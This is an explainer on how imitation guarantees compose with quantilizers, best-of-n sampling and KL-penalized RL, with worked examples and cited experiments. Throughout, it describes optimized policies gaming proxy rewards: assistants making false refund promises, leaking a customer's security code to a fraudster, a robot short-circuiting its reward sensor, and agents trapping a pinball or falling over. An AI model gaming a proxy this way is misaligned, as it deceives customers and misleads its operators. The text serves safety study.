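# How imitation guarantees compose with KL-regularized optimization on top of an imitator

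## Background: the human, the imitator and the optimized policy

KL-regularized optimization pushes a model towards higher scores while limiting how far its behaviour moves from that of an earlier model. It measures that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The earlier model is usually an imitator, trained to reproduce what people write or do. Part of the method's appeal is a safety argument. People almost never do certain harmful things, so a good copy of people should almost never do them, and neither should a model that stays near the copy. The argument depends on the imitator being close to people and the optimized model being close to the imitator, but these two distances are different quantities.

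### One assistant, three distributions

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer its customers' written questions. It collects replies that its support staff wrote and trains a language model to imitate them. It then trains another model to predict, from the text of a reply, how satisfied the customer will be, and it tunes the assistant to raise that prediction.

The human distribution, H, gives the probability that the staff would write each possible reply to a given question. The imitator, B, is the model after training on the staff's replies. Researchers also call it the base policy or reference policy, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The optimized policy, P, is the distribution of replies after the tuning.

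Predicted satisfaction is the proxy reward, the score that the company optimizes. The true reward is how good the reply is for the people involved, and the gap between the two is the reward error. For example, a reply that promises a refund the company does not give has a high proxy reward, because a customer reading it would be delighted, but a low true reward.

Real assistants have been trained in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers trained a model to imitate about 10,000 mostly human-written examples, then trained a reward model on comparisons between replies to roughly 100,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning to optimize the imitator against that reward model. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and gives that as the reason for keeping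 P close to a reference model.

Optimization on top of B can take several forms. A quantilizer ranks B's replies by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from B and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. KL-penalized reinforcement learning changes the model to maximize expected proxy reward minus λ times KL(P‖B), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

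### What training on log loss controls

Language models learn to imitate by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how these predictions are scored with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average of these scores over every token in the data is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

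The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the token losses add up to the reply's negative log probability. Lowering the loss therefore makes the staff's complete replies more probable under B. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training this way is a special case of behaviour cloning, the standard way of learning a policy from recordings of a demonstrator.

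With x standing for a whole reply, the expected loss splits in two:

−Σ H(x) log B(x) = −Σ H(x) log H(x) + Σ H(x) log [H(x)/B(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of H, which measures how varied the staff's replies are. The second term is KL(H‖B), which is zero only when B equals H. Training cannot change the entropy, so whatever lowers the loss lowers KL(H‖B) by the same amount.

Developers can't compute KL(H‖B) from a training run, though, because nobody knows H(x). *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the loss is an upper bound on KL(H‖B) that developers can estimate. The difference in KL(H‖B) between two imitators is easier to measure. When both are scored on the same text, the entropy of H cancels, so the difference in KL(H‖B) equals the difference in loss, measured in nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Recent differences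 are large. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports losses for OpenAI's base models on a held-out sample of the company's own code, where whoever wrote the code stands in for H. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to those losses and finds that they fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026.

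Imitation is improving quickly, as measured by the loss. But KL(H‖B) is an average over what humans write. A reply that humans never write has zero weight in that average, and it matters only because the probability B assigns to it leaves less for the replies humans do write.

### Measuring the difference

The KL divergence between distributions P and Q, written KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(P/Q) under P, so KL(H‖B) is an average over human replies and KL(B‖H) is an average over the imitator's replies. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. The density ratio B(x)/H(x) is how many times as likely a reply x is under B as under H, and a bounded density ratio means this ratio never exceeds some constant c. The chi-squared divergence of B from H is the average of B/H over the imitator's replies, minus one. Large ratios weigh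 far more in it than in KL because it averages the ratio itself instead of the logarithm. Rényi divergences are a related family with an adjustable weight on large ratios.

Reduce every reply to a yes-or-no question and all of these become short sums. Let the question be whether the reply contains a false promise of a refund, and suppose the staff write one in a million replies like that and the imitator one in a thousand. Then

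KL(H‖B) = 0.000001 × ln(0.001) + 0.999999 × ln(0.999999/0.999) ≈ 0.00099 nats

KL(B‖H) = 0.001 × ln(1000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0059 nats

Total variation is the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.001. The largest density ratio is 1,000, and chi-squared is 0.000999²/0.000001 plus a negligible term, or about 1. The table compares this case with a harmless habit (opening with an apology) and with a staff who never make false promises.

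| Event | H | B | KL(H‖B) | KL(B‖H) | Total variation | Largest B/H | Chi-squared of B from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with an apology | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| False refund promise, rare among staff | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.0059 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| False refund promise, never made by staff | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | infinite | 0.001 | infinite | infinite |

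The two directions of KL are nearly equal for the apology, but for the refund KL(H‖B) stays small while KL(B‖H) does not. Apologizing somewhat too often adds about twenty times as much to the imitator's loss as making false promises a thousand times as often as the human does, so a developer who watches only the loss will fix the apologies first.

If humans never produce an event and B gives it probability b, then KL(H‖B) is at least −ln(1−b), which is roughly b when b is small. A divergence of ε therefore caps the imitator's probability of the event at 1−e^(−ε), slightly less than ε. If ε is 0.001, B makes false promises in at most about one reply in a thousand, which a company might accept if it deployed B without optimization. Optimization can make these rare replies common. Suppose predicted satisfaction ranks a false promise of a refund above every honest reply. If B makes such promises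 at the maximum rate of one in a thousand, best-of-n sampling from B with n = 1,000 sends one about 63% of the time. The same procedure would send one about 0.1% of the time if it sampled from staff who make one such promise in a million replies.

The opposite mistake, giving too little probability to something humans do, can increase log loss far more. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-outcome model fitted by counting. If an outcome has a true frequency of one in a thousand, a sample of a thousand replies has about a 37% chance of missing it. The fitted model then gives it probability zero, and KL(H‖B) is infinite. Log loss therefore has no upper bound when an imitator rules out a real human reply, whereas leaving a small probability on inhuman replies adds almost nothing to the loss.

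The optimizer's penalty, KL(P‖B), is an average over the optimized policy's own replies, and it grows when P favours replies that are improbable under B. This is a sensible choice for safety. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a limit on total variation, which behaves much worse. A limit of 0.01 would let the optimizer move one percent of its probability onto false refund promises even if neither the staff nor the imitator ever made one. If KL(P‖B) is finite, any reply that is impossible under B is also impossible under P. But very few replies are impossible under B, for the reason just given.

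### One token or a whole reply

Developers usually report log loss per token, which makes the figures look small. The divergence over a whole reply is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains, so it generally grows with length. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the whole-sequence KL(H‖B) at the end of training rose in proportion to sequence length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token reply accumulates 6 nats. The cap 1−e^(−ε) on the imitator's probability of producing events that humans never produce is then 99.8%, which barely constrains it.

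A KL budget, meaning an upper limit on KL(P‖B) over a whole output or episode, can seem negligible per token yet allow a large change in behavior. If P is B restricted to some set of replies, KL(P‖B) equals minus the logarithm of the set's probability under B. Ten nats is enough to confine P to a set with probability e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Spread over 256 tokens, the episode length in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, that is only 0.04 nats per token. They advise people who tune language models to consider the total KL.

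Each token's divergence in the expected sum depends on the text before it, which comes from the first distribution in the KL. KL(H‖B) therefore compares H and B only on openings that humans wrote. If P begins a reply in a way no human would, the log loss gives no evidence about how B continues from there.

Another measure of imitation, the squared Hellinger distance, sums the squared differences between the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, for log-loss training over whole trajectories, this is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1−δ, for n demonstrations and |Π| candidate models. The bound has no term for trajectory length. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the imitator's average then falls below the humans' by at most the Hellinger distance. The bound requires that one of the candidate models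 match H exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when none does, next-token training can select a model whose error grows with length even though a good candidate was available. A small Hellinger distance also allows large relative increases in rare behaviour. When the false promises rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, the squared distance is about 0.0009.

### Is the optimized policy close to the human?

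P can be far from H even if B is close to H and P stays close to B, because KL divergences do not obey the triangle inequality. Training makes KL(H‖B) small, and the optimizer's penalty or budget keeps KL(P‖B) small. The safety argument would be supported by a small KL(P‖H), which measures how much more likely the optimized assistant is than the staff to write a given text, averaged over the text the assistant writes. Cohen and colleagues pose the problem in these terms and stress that an imitator can be counted on only to keep KL(H‖B) small.

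A developer also cannot measure KL(P‖H) directly, because H's probabilities are unknown and only a finite set of H's replies is available. P and B are both models, so their probabilities can be computed for any text. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes an unbiased estimator of the divergence between two such models, which samples strings and computes the divergence exactly at each token position.

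Closeness to H is useful only if H is safe, which is an assumption. Support staff misread questions, give out wrong prices and lose their tempers, and a policy close to them would do the same at about the same rate. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the demonstrators can be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. In the running example, these might be making false refund promises or giving one customer's card number to another.

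Reliable avoidance depends partly on scale. If staff lapse once in a million replies, an assistant that sends ten million replies a day will, at that rate, lapse about ten times a day. It also depends on the question. The staff's record covers only the questions they received, so for a question unlike any of those, H is a guess about what they would have done. The demonstrators may also be models rather than people, in which case the assumption has to hold for those models. Lambert reports that the imitation data for Tülu 3, an open training recipe with about a million examples, came mainly from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

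Where it does hold, H(E) is close to zero for certain events E. The safety argument requires an upper bound on P(E) that follows from this.

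## Quantilizers and the premises of their guarantee

Quantilizers have a bound of this kind. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, suggests a base policy that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, so that the agent behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Taylor's bound compares the quantilizer with the base policy, B, and any error in B's imitation of the human is multiplied by the same factor.

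### The definition and the bound

Choose a number q between 0 and 1 and rank all possible replies by proxy reward. Go down the list from the top until the replies so far have a total probability of q under B. The q-quantilizer samples from B restricted to those replies, so its distribution P is

P(x) = B(x)/q for replies above the cutoff, and 0 for replies below it.

A reply that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most B(x)/q. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top tenth of B. With q = 1 the quantilizer is B itself, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to the replies B could produce.

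No reply is more than 1/q times as likely under P as under B, which is a bounded density ratio. Now let C(x) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ P(x) C(x) ≤ Σ [B(x)/q] C(x) = (1/q) Σ B(x) C(x)

and that is the whole proof. Nobody has to know what the cost is or write it down. If C is 1 for the replies in some set E and 0 for all others, the inequality becomes P(E) ≤ B(E)/q, an upper bound on how often the optimized policy does the bad thing. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

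Taylor also proved that no other policy gets more expected proxy reward under the same restriction. Suppose a company requires that, for every non-negative cost, the expected cost of P be at most 1/q times that of B. For a cost that is 1 for a single reply x and 0 for all others, this means P(x) ≤ B(x)/q, and the same cap applies to every reply. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy reward under these caps by giving the reply with the highest proxy reward all the probability its cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probability runs out.

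The bound on cost can also be read as a bound on true reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer cares about but left out of the proxy. If the implicit reward is never positive and its average under B is at least −k, then the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. Lowering q raises the expected proxy reward but also the possible loss, k/q.

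### An example with refund promises

Suppose the customer-service assistant's replies fall into three groups. Under B, 90% are routine, with a predicted satisfaction of 5, and 9.9% are unusually helpful, with a predicted satisfaction of 8. The remaining 0.1% falsely promise a refund. Their predicted satisfaction is 10, but each one does damage that the company would value at 100 points if it knew.

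| q | Expected proxy reward | Share of false promises | Expected hidden cost | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 5.30 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 5.20 |
| 0.5 | 5.60 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 5.40 |
| 0.1 | 8.02 | 1% | 1 | 7.02 |
| 0.01 | 8.20 | 10% | 10 | −1.80 |
| 0.001 | 10.00 | 100% | 100 | −90.00 |

The hidden cost in every row is exactly 1/q times the cost under B. The bound is tight because false promises rank highest and so always fall in the selected fraction. With q = 0.1, the assistant is clearly better than the imitator. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.18 points of predicted satisfaction and makes the assistant worse than useless. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which cites quantilizers as an alternative to maximizers, describes them as capable "without necessarily overoptimizing". The "necessarily" is needed because a quantilizer does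 overoptimize when q is too small.

The company sees only the second column. To choose q well, it needs an estimate of k, the average hidden cost under B, which the theorem does not provide.

### The base has to be safe already

Because the bound is a multiple of B's expected cost, it is useful only if that cost is small. Choosing randomly among good options does not make an agent safe if B is badly chosen. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that, for most reward functions, a quantilizer whose base is uniform over the available outcomes is at least as likely to choose from the larger of two suitably related sets of outcomes as from the smaller. The same tendency leads maximizers towards power, since an agent with more resources and options can reach more outcomes. A base made from human behaviour avoids this to the extent that humans rarely seize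 power in the same situation.

The same reasoning answers an old objection to agents that aim for "good enough", which is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do the job, since a maximizer would certainly clear the threshold. MIRI points out that a quantilizer need not do this. If the people whose actions B models would launch a maximizer in one case in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one in ten million. But the bound offers little protection if those people ordinarily delegate to powerful AI systems.

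### Hidden benefits

In the example, the proxy could only overstate the true reward. Suppose that one routine reply in 10,000 also warns a customer to stop using a dangerous product, and that each warning is worth 1,000 points that predicted satisfaction leaves out. Under B, these warnings add an average of 0.1 points per reply, which exactly cancels the damage from false promises, so k is zero. By the formula "proxy reward minus k/q", a 0.1-quantilizer should then get at least 8.02 points. It gets only 7.02, because it drops all the warnings along with the other routine replies and makes ten times as many false promises. If both hidden effects were a hundred times larger, imitation would still average 5.30, but the quantilizer would average about −92.

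Ordinary actions often have large good and bad effects, most of them unforeseen, and a base distribution can look harmless on average because these effects roughly cancel. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor identified, noting that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different limits on the implicit reward. In each case, the average implicit reward under B is at least −k, and L is a fixed positive number.

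| Limit on the implicit reward | Best strategy in the worst case | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above L | Quantilizer, with q chosen to suit | Its expected proxy reward − k/q − L(1−q)/q |
| Never below −L | Maximizer or exact imitator, whichever guarantee is higher | Highest proxy reward − L, or B's expected proxy reward − k |
| No limit | Exact imitator | B's expected proxy reward − k |

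Taylor's argument still works if the implicit reward has an upper limit L, because L minus the implicit reward is then a non-negative cost. The average of this cost under B is at most L + k, the quantilizer multiplies that average by at most 1/q, and rearranging gives the expression in the table. With q = 0.01, the extra term adds 99L to the possible loss, so the limit on hidden benefits has to be low for the guarantee to be useful.

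If hidden losses are bounded by L but hidden benefits are unbounded, B's good average guarantees nothing about the replies the quantilizer chooses. All the hidden benefits might be at the bottom of the ranking, which the quantilizer ignores, so it may lose the full L on every reply. A maximizer risks the same loss but gets more proxy reward.

If hidden losses and hidden benefits are both unbounded, any departure from B can be disastrous. A policy that differs from B must take some action more often than B does and another less often. Suppose the first action has a huge hidden loss and the second a huge hidden benefit, and the two cancel under B. The demonstrations still look fine on average, but the policy's expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

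The usefulness of the quantilizer's guarantee therefore depends on the task. Assuming a low limit on hidden benefits seems reasonable for a reply about opening hours, because the reply can go wrong in many ways the company never thought of, but it is hard to see how it could be thousands of points better than expected. The same assumption does not seem reasonable for an agent that runs a business or does research, because its choices can have large consequences, good or bad, that no proxy measures. In that case, Carey's result favours imitation.

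### More than one decision

Taylor's theorem applies to a single draw from B. An assistant that quantilizes each of T successive decisions can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 1/q at every step, making the whole sequence up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it is under B.

Suppose a fraudster wants a customer's six-digit security code and asks for one digit per message. Under B, each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of disclosing the digit, so the full code leaks in one conversation in a million. Answers that disclose a digit rank highest because they please the fraudster. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to each message therefore discloses every digit in every conversation. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to the whole conversation would leak the code in at most one conversation in 100,000.

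The expected number of disclosed digits goes up only tenfold, from 0.6 to 6, which is what the one-step bound allows. If each digit did separate harm, quantilizing message by message would be acceptable, but here the harm comes from the digits in combination. More generally, the factor stays at 1/q for any number of decisions when the total harm is a sum over decisions and earlier choices do not change later situations.

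Language models make a decision at every token, so the problem appears within a single reply. Dropping the worst tenth of B's probability at each token (q = 0.9) can make a 300-token reply up to about 5 × 10^13 times as likely as it is under B. Quantilizing whole replies avoids this but optimizes much less per token. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole replies has a KL divergence from B of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is less than 0.008 nats per token for a 300-token reply.

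Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 work, which LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists among later writing on the idea, falls between these two options. It considers a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward and the hidden penalty both depend only on the state, and the penalty is never negative. A policy's expected reward and penalty therefore depend only on the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. Z_P(s) denotes this share for the optimized policy, and Z_B(s) denotes it for the base policy.

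Suppose the average penalty under B is at most 1. The worst penalty function for P puts everything on the state where Z_P(s)/Z_B(s) is largest, and P's average penalty is then equal to that ratio. The policy with the best guarantee therefore maximizes

average reward − η × [largest value of Z_P(s)/Z_B(s) over all states]

where η is a number that sets how large the hidden penalty may be. The agent pays for visiting some state far more often than the base does, and the probabilities of entire histories drop out. Kosoy shows that when the discount is geometric (each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before), the best policy needs to know only the current state, and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy it may have to randomize, and in general it no longer amounts to sampling from the top fraction of anything.

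In the fraud example, the state description would still have to include which digits the caller already has, because otherwise no penalty on states could express the harm. The calculation also assumes that the transition probabilities are known, which for a conversation would require a model of how every customer responds.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats a different version of the problem, without a human demonstrator. The agent observes a reward in each of N states, and in at most m of them the observed reward is corrupt, meaning it may differ from the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The quantilizing version of the agent wanders until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an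 observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful: at least a fraction 1−δ of the states have reward δ or more. At most m of the states the agent picks from are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. Its average true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − m/[(1−δ)N])

which is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/N). If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the truth. Under the same assumptions, there are environments where an agent that maximizes observed reward loses nearly everything. So does one that tries to infer the true reward from the observed one, because it too settles on a single favourite state, and that state may be corrupt.

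The result assumes that the agent can stay in one state. If it has to keep moving, sampling from high-reward policies instead of high-reward states does not work, because many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. In the shower example, the robot would choose at random among routes to the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to draw their reward from separate sets of states, and pick each policy with a probability proportional to the size of its set. The resulting bound can be weak, since an agent that spends most of its time travelling collects little reward in any one state. They describe the general algorithm as unsuitable for practical use.

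### Early experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the other tiles are worth 0.1. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, settled on the corrupt tile and averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilizer with δ = 0.8 had almost the same observed reward, but its true reward averaged 0.77 over 100 runs. With one goal tile, that average fell to 0.05 because the quantilizer had little to choose from besides the corrupt tile. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.38. Results varied a lot between runs, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and sticks with it.

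These agents could visit every tile. An agent that starts from human behaviour has only a finite record of it, whereas the theorem assumes that the quantilizer can sample from B exactly. Sampling is easy when B is a trained model. The quantilizer draws many replies, ranks them and chooses one at random from the top fraction q. Best-of-n approximates this, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that, because every output comes from B, its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under B and the number of draws. A very small q requires an impractical number of draws.

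Carey's 2019 experiments instead trained the quantilizer directly. The method ranks the recorded human attempts by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q and trains a network to imitate only those. Carey names two sources of error that this adds and the theorem does not cover. The network is trained on samples from the base distribution rather than on the distribution itself, and it only approximates the quantilizer's distribution.

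Carey built three test environments from existing games and simulations by changing the reward.

| Environment | Human trajectories | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | How far right the car is | −1 for every step until the car finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
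| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

In all three tasks, the maximizer, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy, got a high proxy reward but a low true reward. The quantilizers outperformed it in each task, but they did not consistently outperform the imitator. In Hopper-RR, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q improved on it little. In Mountain Car-RR and Video Pinball-RR, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this is true only of the maximizers.

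The pattern of results doesn't follow the theory either. Quantilizers have a guarantee only in Video Pinball-RR, because it is the only one of the three environments where the implicit reward has an upper limit (the bumper penalty can only subtract). But they did best in Hopper-RR, where people who leaned forward more also tended to travel further, so the top of the proxy ranking did contain better attempts. The guarantee concerns the worst case, which these tasks weren't built to represent.

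The amount of data may also have mattered. One percent of 3,835 trajectories is 38, and one percent of 380 is about four, which is very little to train a network on. A more selective quantilizer learns from fewer examples, which can offset the benefit of being selective. The networks for Mountain Car-RR and Hopper-RR had two layers of 20 units each, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a large pretrained model would behave with the same method.

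*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds a similar trade-off without retraining, in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The method draws 75 candidate actions and picks one at random, with probabilities that favour high scores from an imperfect verifier. Without this selection, the robot policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised that by eight or nine percentage points. Favouring high scores only very weakly lost most of the gain, while favouring them too strongly led the method to pick candidates whose scores were overestimated. No single setting was best for both safe completion and rule violations under every type of verifier error.

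## Best-of-n sampling and KL-penalized reinforcement learning compared

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of any reply by at most 1/q. Language-model developers more often use best-of-n sampling or KL-penalized reinforcement learning. These methods also reweight B's replies, so we can compare all three by the most each can multiply B's probability of a single reply. Finding this maximum for KL-penalized reinforcement learning requires knowing the training's target policy.

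### The exponential tilt

Let r(x) be the proxy reward of a reply x. KL-penalized reinforcement learning looks for the policy P that maximizes

Σ P(x) r(x) − λ Σ P(x) log [P(x)/B(x)]

Define a distribution T by

T(x) = B(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under B, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = λ log [T(x)/B(x)] + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels B and leaves

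λ log Z − λ KL(P‖T)

P appears only in the divergence, which is zero when P equals T and positive otherwise. So the best policy is T, the exponential tilt. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that a fixed KL budget gives the same formula, with λ chosen so that the policy uses the whole budget.

Each extra λ of proxy reward multiplies a reply's probability, relative to the other replies, by e (about 2.7). Two replies with equal proxy reward keep the relative probability they had under B, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. For example, if the reward model gives a careful reply and a misleading one the same score, their relative frequency is the same as in the imitator. The forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*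 treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with B as the prior.

Z is at least exp(r_min/λ), where r_min is the lowest reward, so T(x)/B(x) is at most exp(reward range/λ). If predicted satisfaction runs from 0 to 10, this bound is e^10, or about 22,000, when λ is 1, and about 485 million when λ is 0.5. If the reward has no upper limit, neither does the ratio. B's KL penalty is zero, and T scores at least as high as B on the penalized objective, so KL(T‖B) is at most the gain in expected proxy reward from B to T, divided by λ.

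These limits apply to T, which no developer can sample from exactly, because choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Training instead moves the network toward T and stops at some point. By the rearranged objective, a trained policy P that falls short of the optimum by ε has KL(P‖T) = ε/λ, but ε can't be measured from a training run because the optimum is unknown. A partly trained policy may also exceed T's density ratio on some replies.

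### What n draws can do

Best-of-n sampling can return a reply only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times the reply's probability under B. The density ratio of best-of-n to B is therefore at most n. Similarly, best-of-n returns a reply from any set E with probability at most 1 − (1−B(E))^n, which is at most n × B(E). These bounds hold for any reward model, whatever the size of its scores, and best-of-n involves no further training that could go wrong.

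To get the KL divergence, give each reply its percentile u in the proxy ranking, written as a number between 0 and 1. If no single reply has a noticeable probability, a draw from B has a uniformly distributed percentile. All n draws fall below u with probability u^n, so the percentile of the winner has density n u^(n−1). The average of log u under that density is −1/n, and hence

KL(P‖B) = log n + (n−1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n

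Researchers used this formula for years as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returned the better output, its KL divergence from B would be only log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

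The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of B's most likely reply. It is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than one, in which case the same reply is unlikely to be drawn twice. This condition usually holds for long customer-service replies, but not for replies to "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues gave that prompt to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the formula was already loose at n of about 20. The error is on the safe side, since the policy's divergence from B is smaller than the formula gives.

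Beirami and colleagues also analyse a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing from B until a reply's proxy reward reaches a fixed threshold. The result is a quantilizer whose q is B's probability of reaching the threshold. Its KL divergence from B is log(1/q), and the procedure needs 1/q draws on average. The developer fixes the threshold rather than q, so q varies from question to question. On a question where one reply in a million reaches the threshold, the density ratio is a million.

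The table gives the formulas. Its last two columns compare the methods at a KL of 1.40 nats, the KL of best-of-10, using the percentile as the proxy reward.

| Method | Largest density ratio | KL(P‖B) | Largest ratio at 1.40 nats | Average percentile at 1.40 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q | log(1/q) | 4.1 (q = 0.246) | 87.7 |
| Best-of-n | At most n | At most log n − (n−1)/n | 10 (n = 10) | 90.9 |
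| Exponential tilt | At most exp(reward range/λ) | At most (gain in proxy reward)/λ | About 11 (λ = 0.09) | 91.0 |

At a fixed KL, the tilt gets the most proxy reward by construction, though its lead over best-of-n is tiny here. The quantilizer gets the least, but has the smallest density ratio that any policy with that KL could have. If the developer instead fixes the density ratio at ten, the quantilizer does better than best-of-n. A 0.1-quantilizer averages the 95th percentile and best-of-10 the 90.9th, as expected from Taylor's theorem on policies under such a cap. Neither method is closer to B in every sense.

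Best-of-n loses some of its protection when it selects a reply block by block. Beirami and colleagues report that this method generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth as many draws. But the likelihood ratios for the blocks multiply, as they do for a quantilizer that acts repeatedly, so best-of-4 on each of ten blocks can make a particular reply about a million times as likely as it is under B.

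### A one-in-a-million event

With the percentile as the reward, the three methods looked similar at 1.40 nats. A KL budget of 1.40 nats also allows very different policies. Suppose B produces some disastrous reply with probability b, one in a million. Best-of-10 raises this to at most one in 100,000.

Now take a policy that produces the disaster with probability p and otherwise behaves like B. Its divergence from B is that of a two-outcome distribution:

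KL(P‖B) = p log(p/b) + (1−p) log[(1−p)/(1−b)]

At p = 0.129 this is

0.129 × ln(129,000) + 0.871 × ln(0.871) ≈ 1.52 − 0.12 = 1.40 nats

so the policy has the same KL as best-of-10 and causes the disaster in about 13% of its replies. No policy with that KL can do worse, because sorting replies into two groups never increases a KL divergence.

Making the event rarer under B helps surprisingly little.

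| Probability under B | Highest probability with a density ratio of 10 | Highest probability with a KL of 1.40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1% | 29% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 13% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 8% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000000001% | 6% |

Making a disastrous reply a thousand times rarer under the imitator adds ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to log(P/B) for that reply. But KL is an average over the policy's replies, so the extra nats are weighted by p, the policy's probability of disaster. The p that a KL budget allows therefore falls only roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/b), where b is the imitator's probability of disaster. Under a density-ratio bound, such as the one for best-of-n, it falls in proportion to b. If the imitator is made a thousand times safer, best-of-n preserves nearly all of that improvement, while a KL budget preserves very little of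 it.

The 13% policy is an exponential tilt. It is the optimum of KL-penalized training if all other replies have the same proxy reward and the disaster's is 11.9λ higher. Real rewards are less uniform, but the example requires only one large reward error on a reply that B almost never gives.

Rényi divergences connect the two kinds of limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, restate the standard result that these divergences never fall as their order rises, from KL at order 1 to the logarithm of the largest density ratio at infinite order. A density ratio of at most c therefore guarantees a KL of at most log c, but a limit on KL does not limit the density ratio. The two policies already differ sharply at order 2, where the divergence is log(1 + chi-squared). Chi-squared from B is about 4.3 for best-of-10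 with no duplicate replies and nearly 17,000 for the 13% policy.

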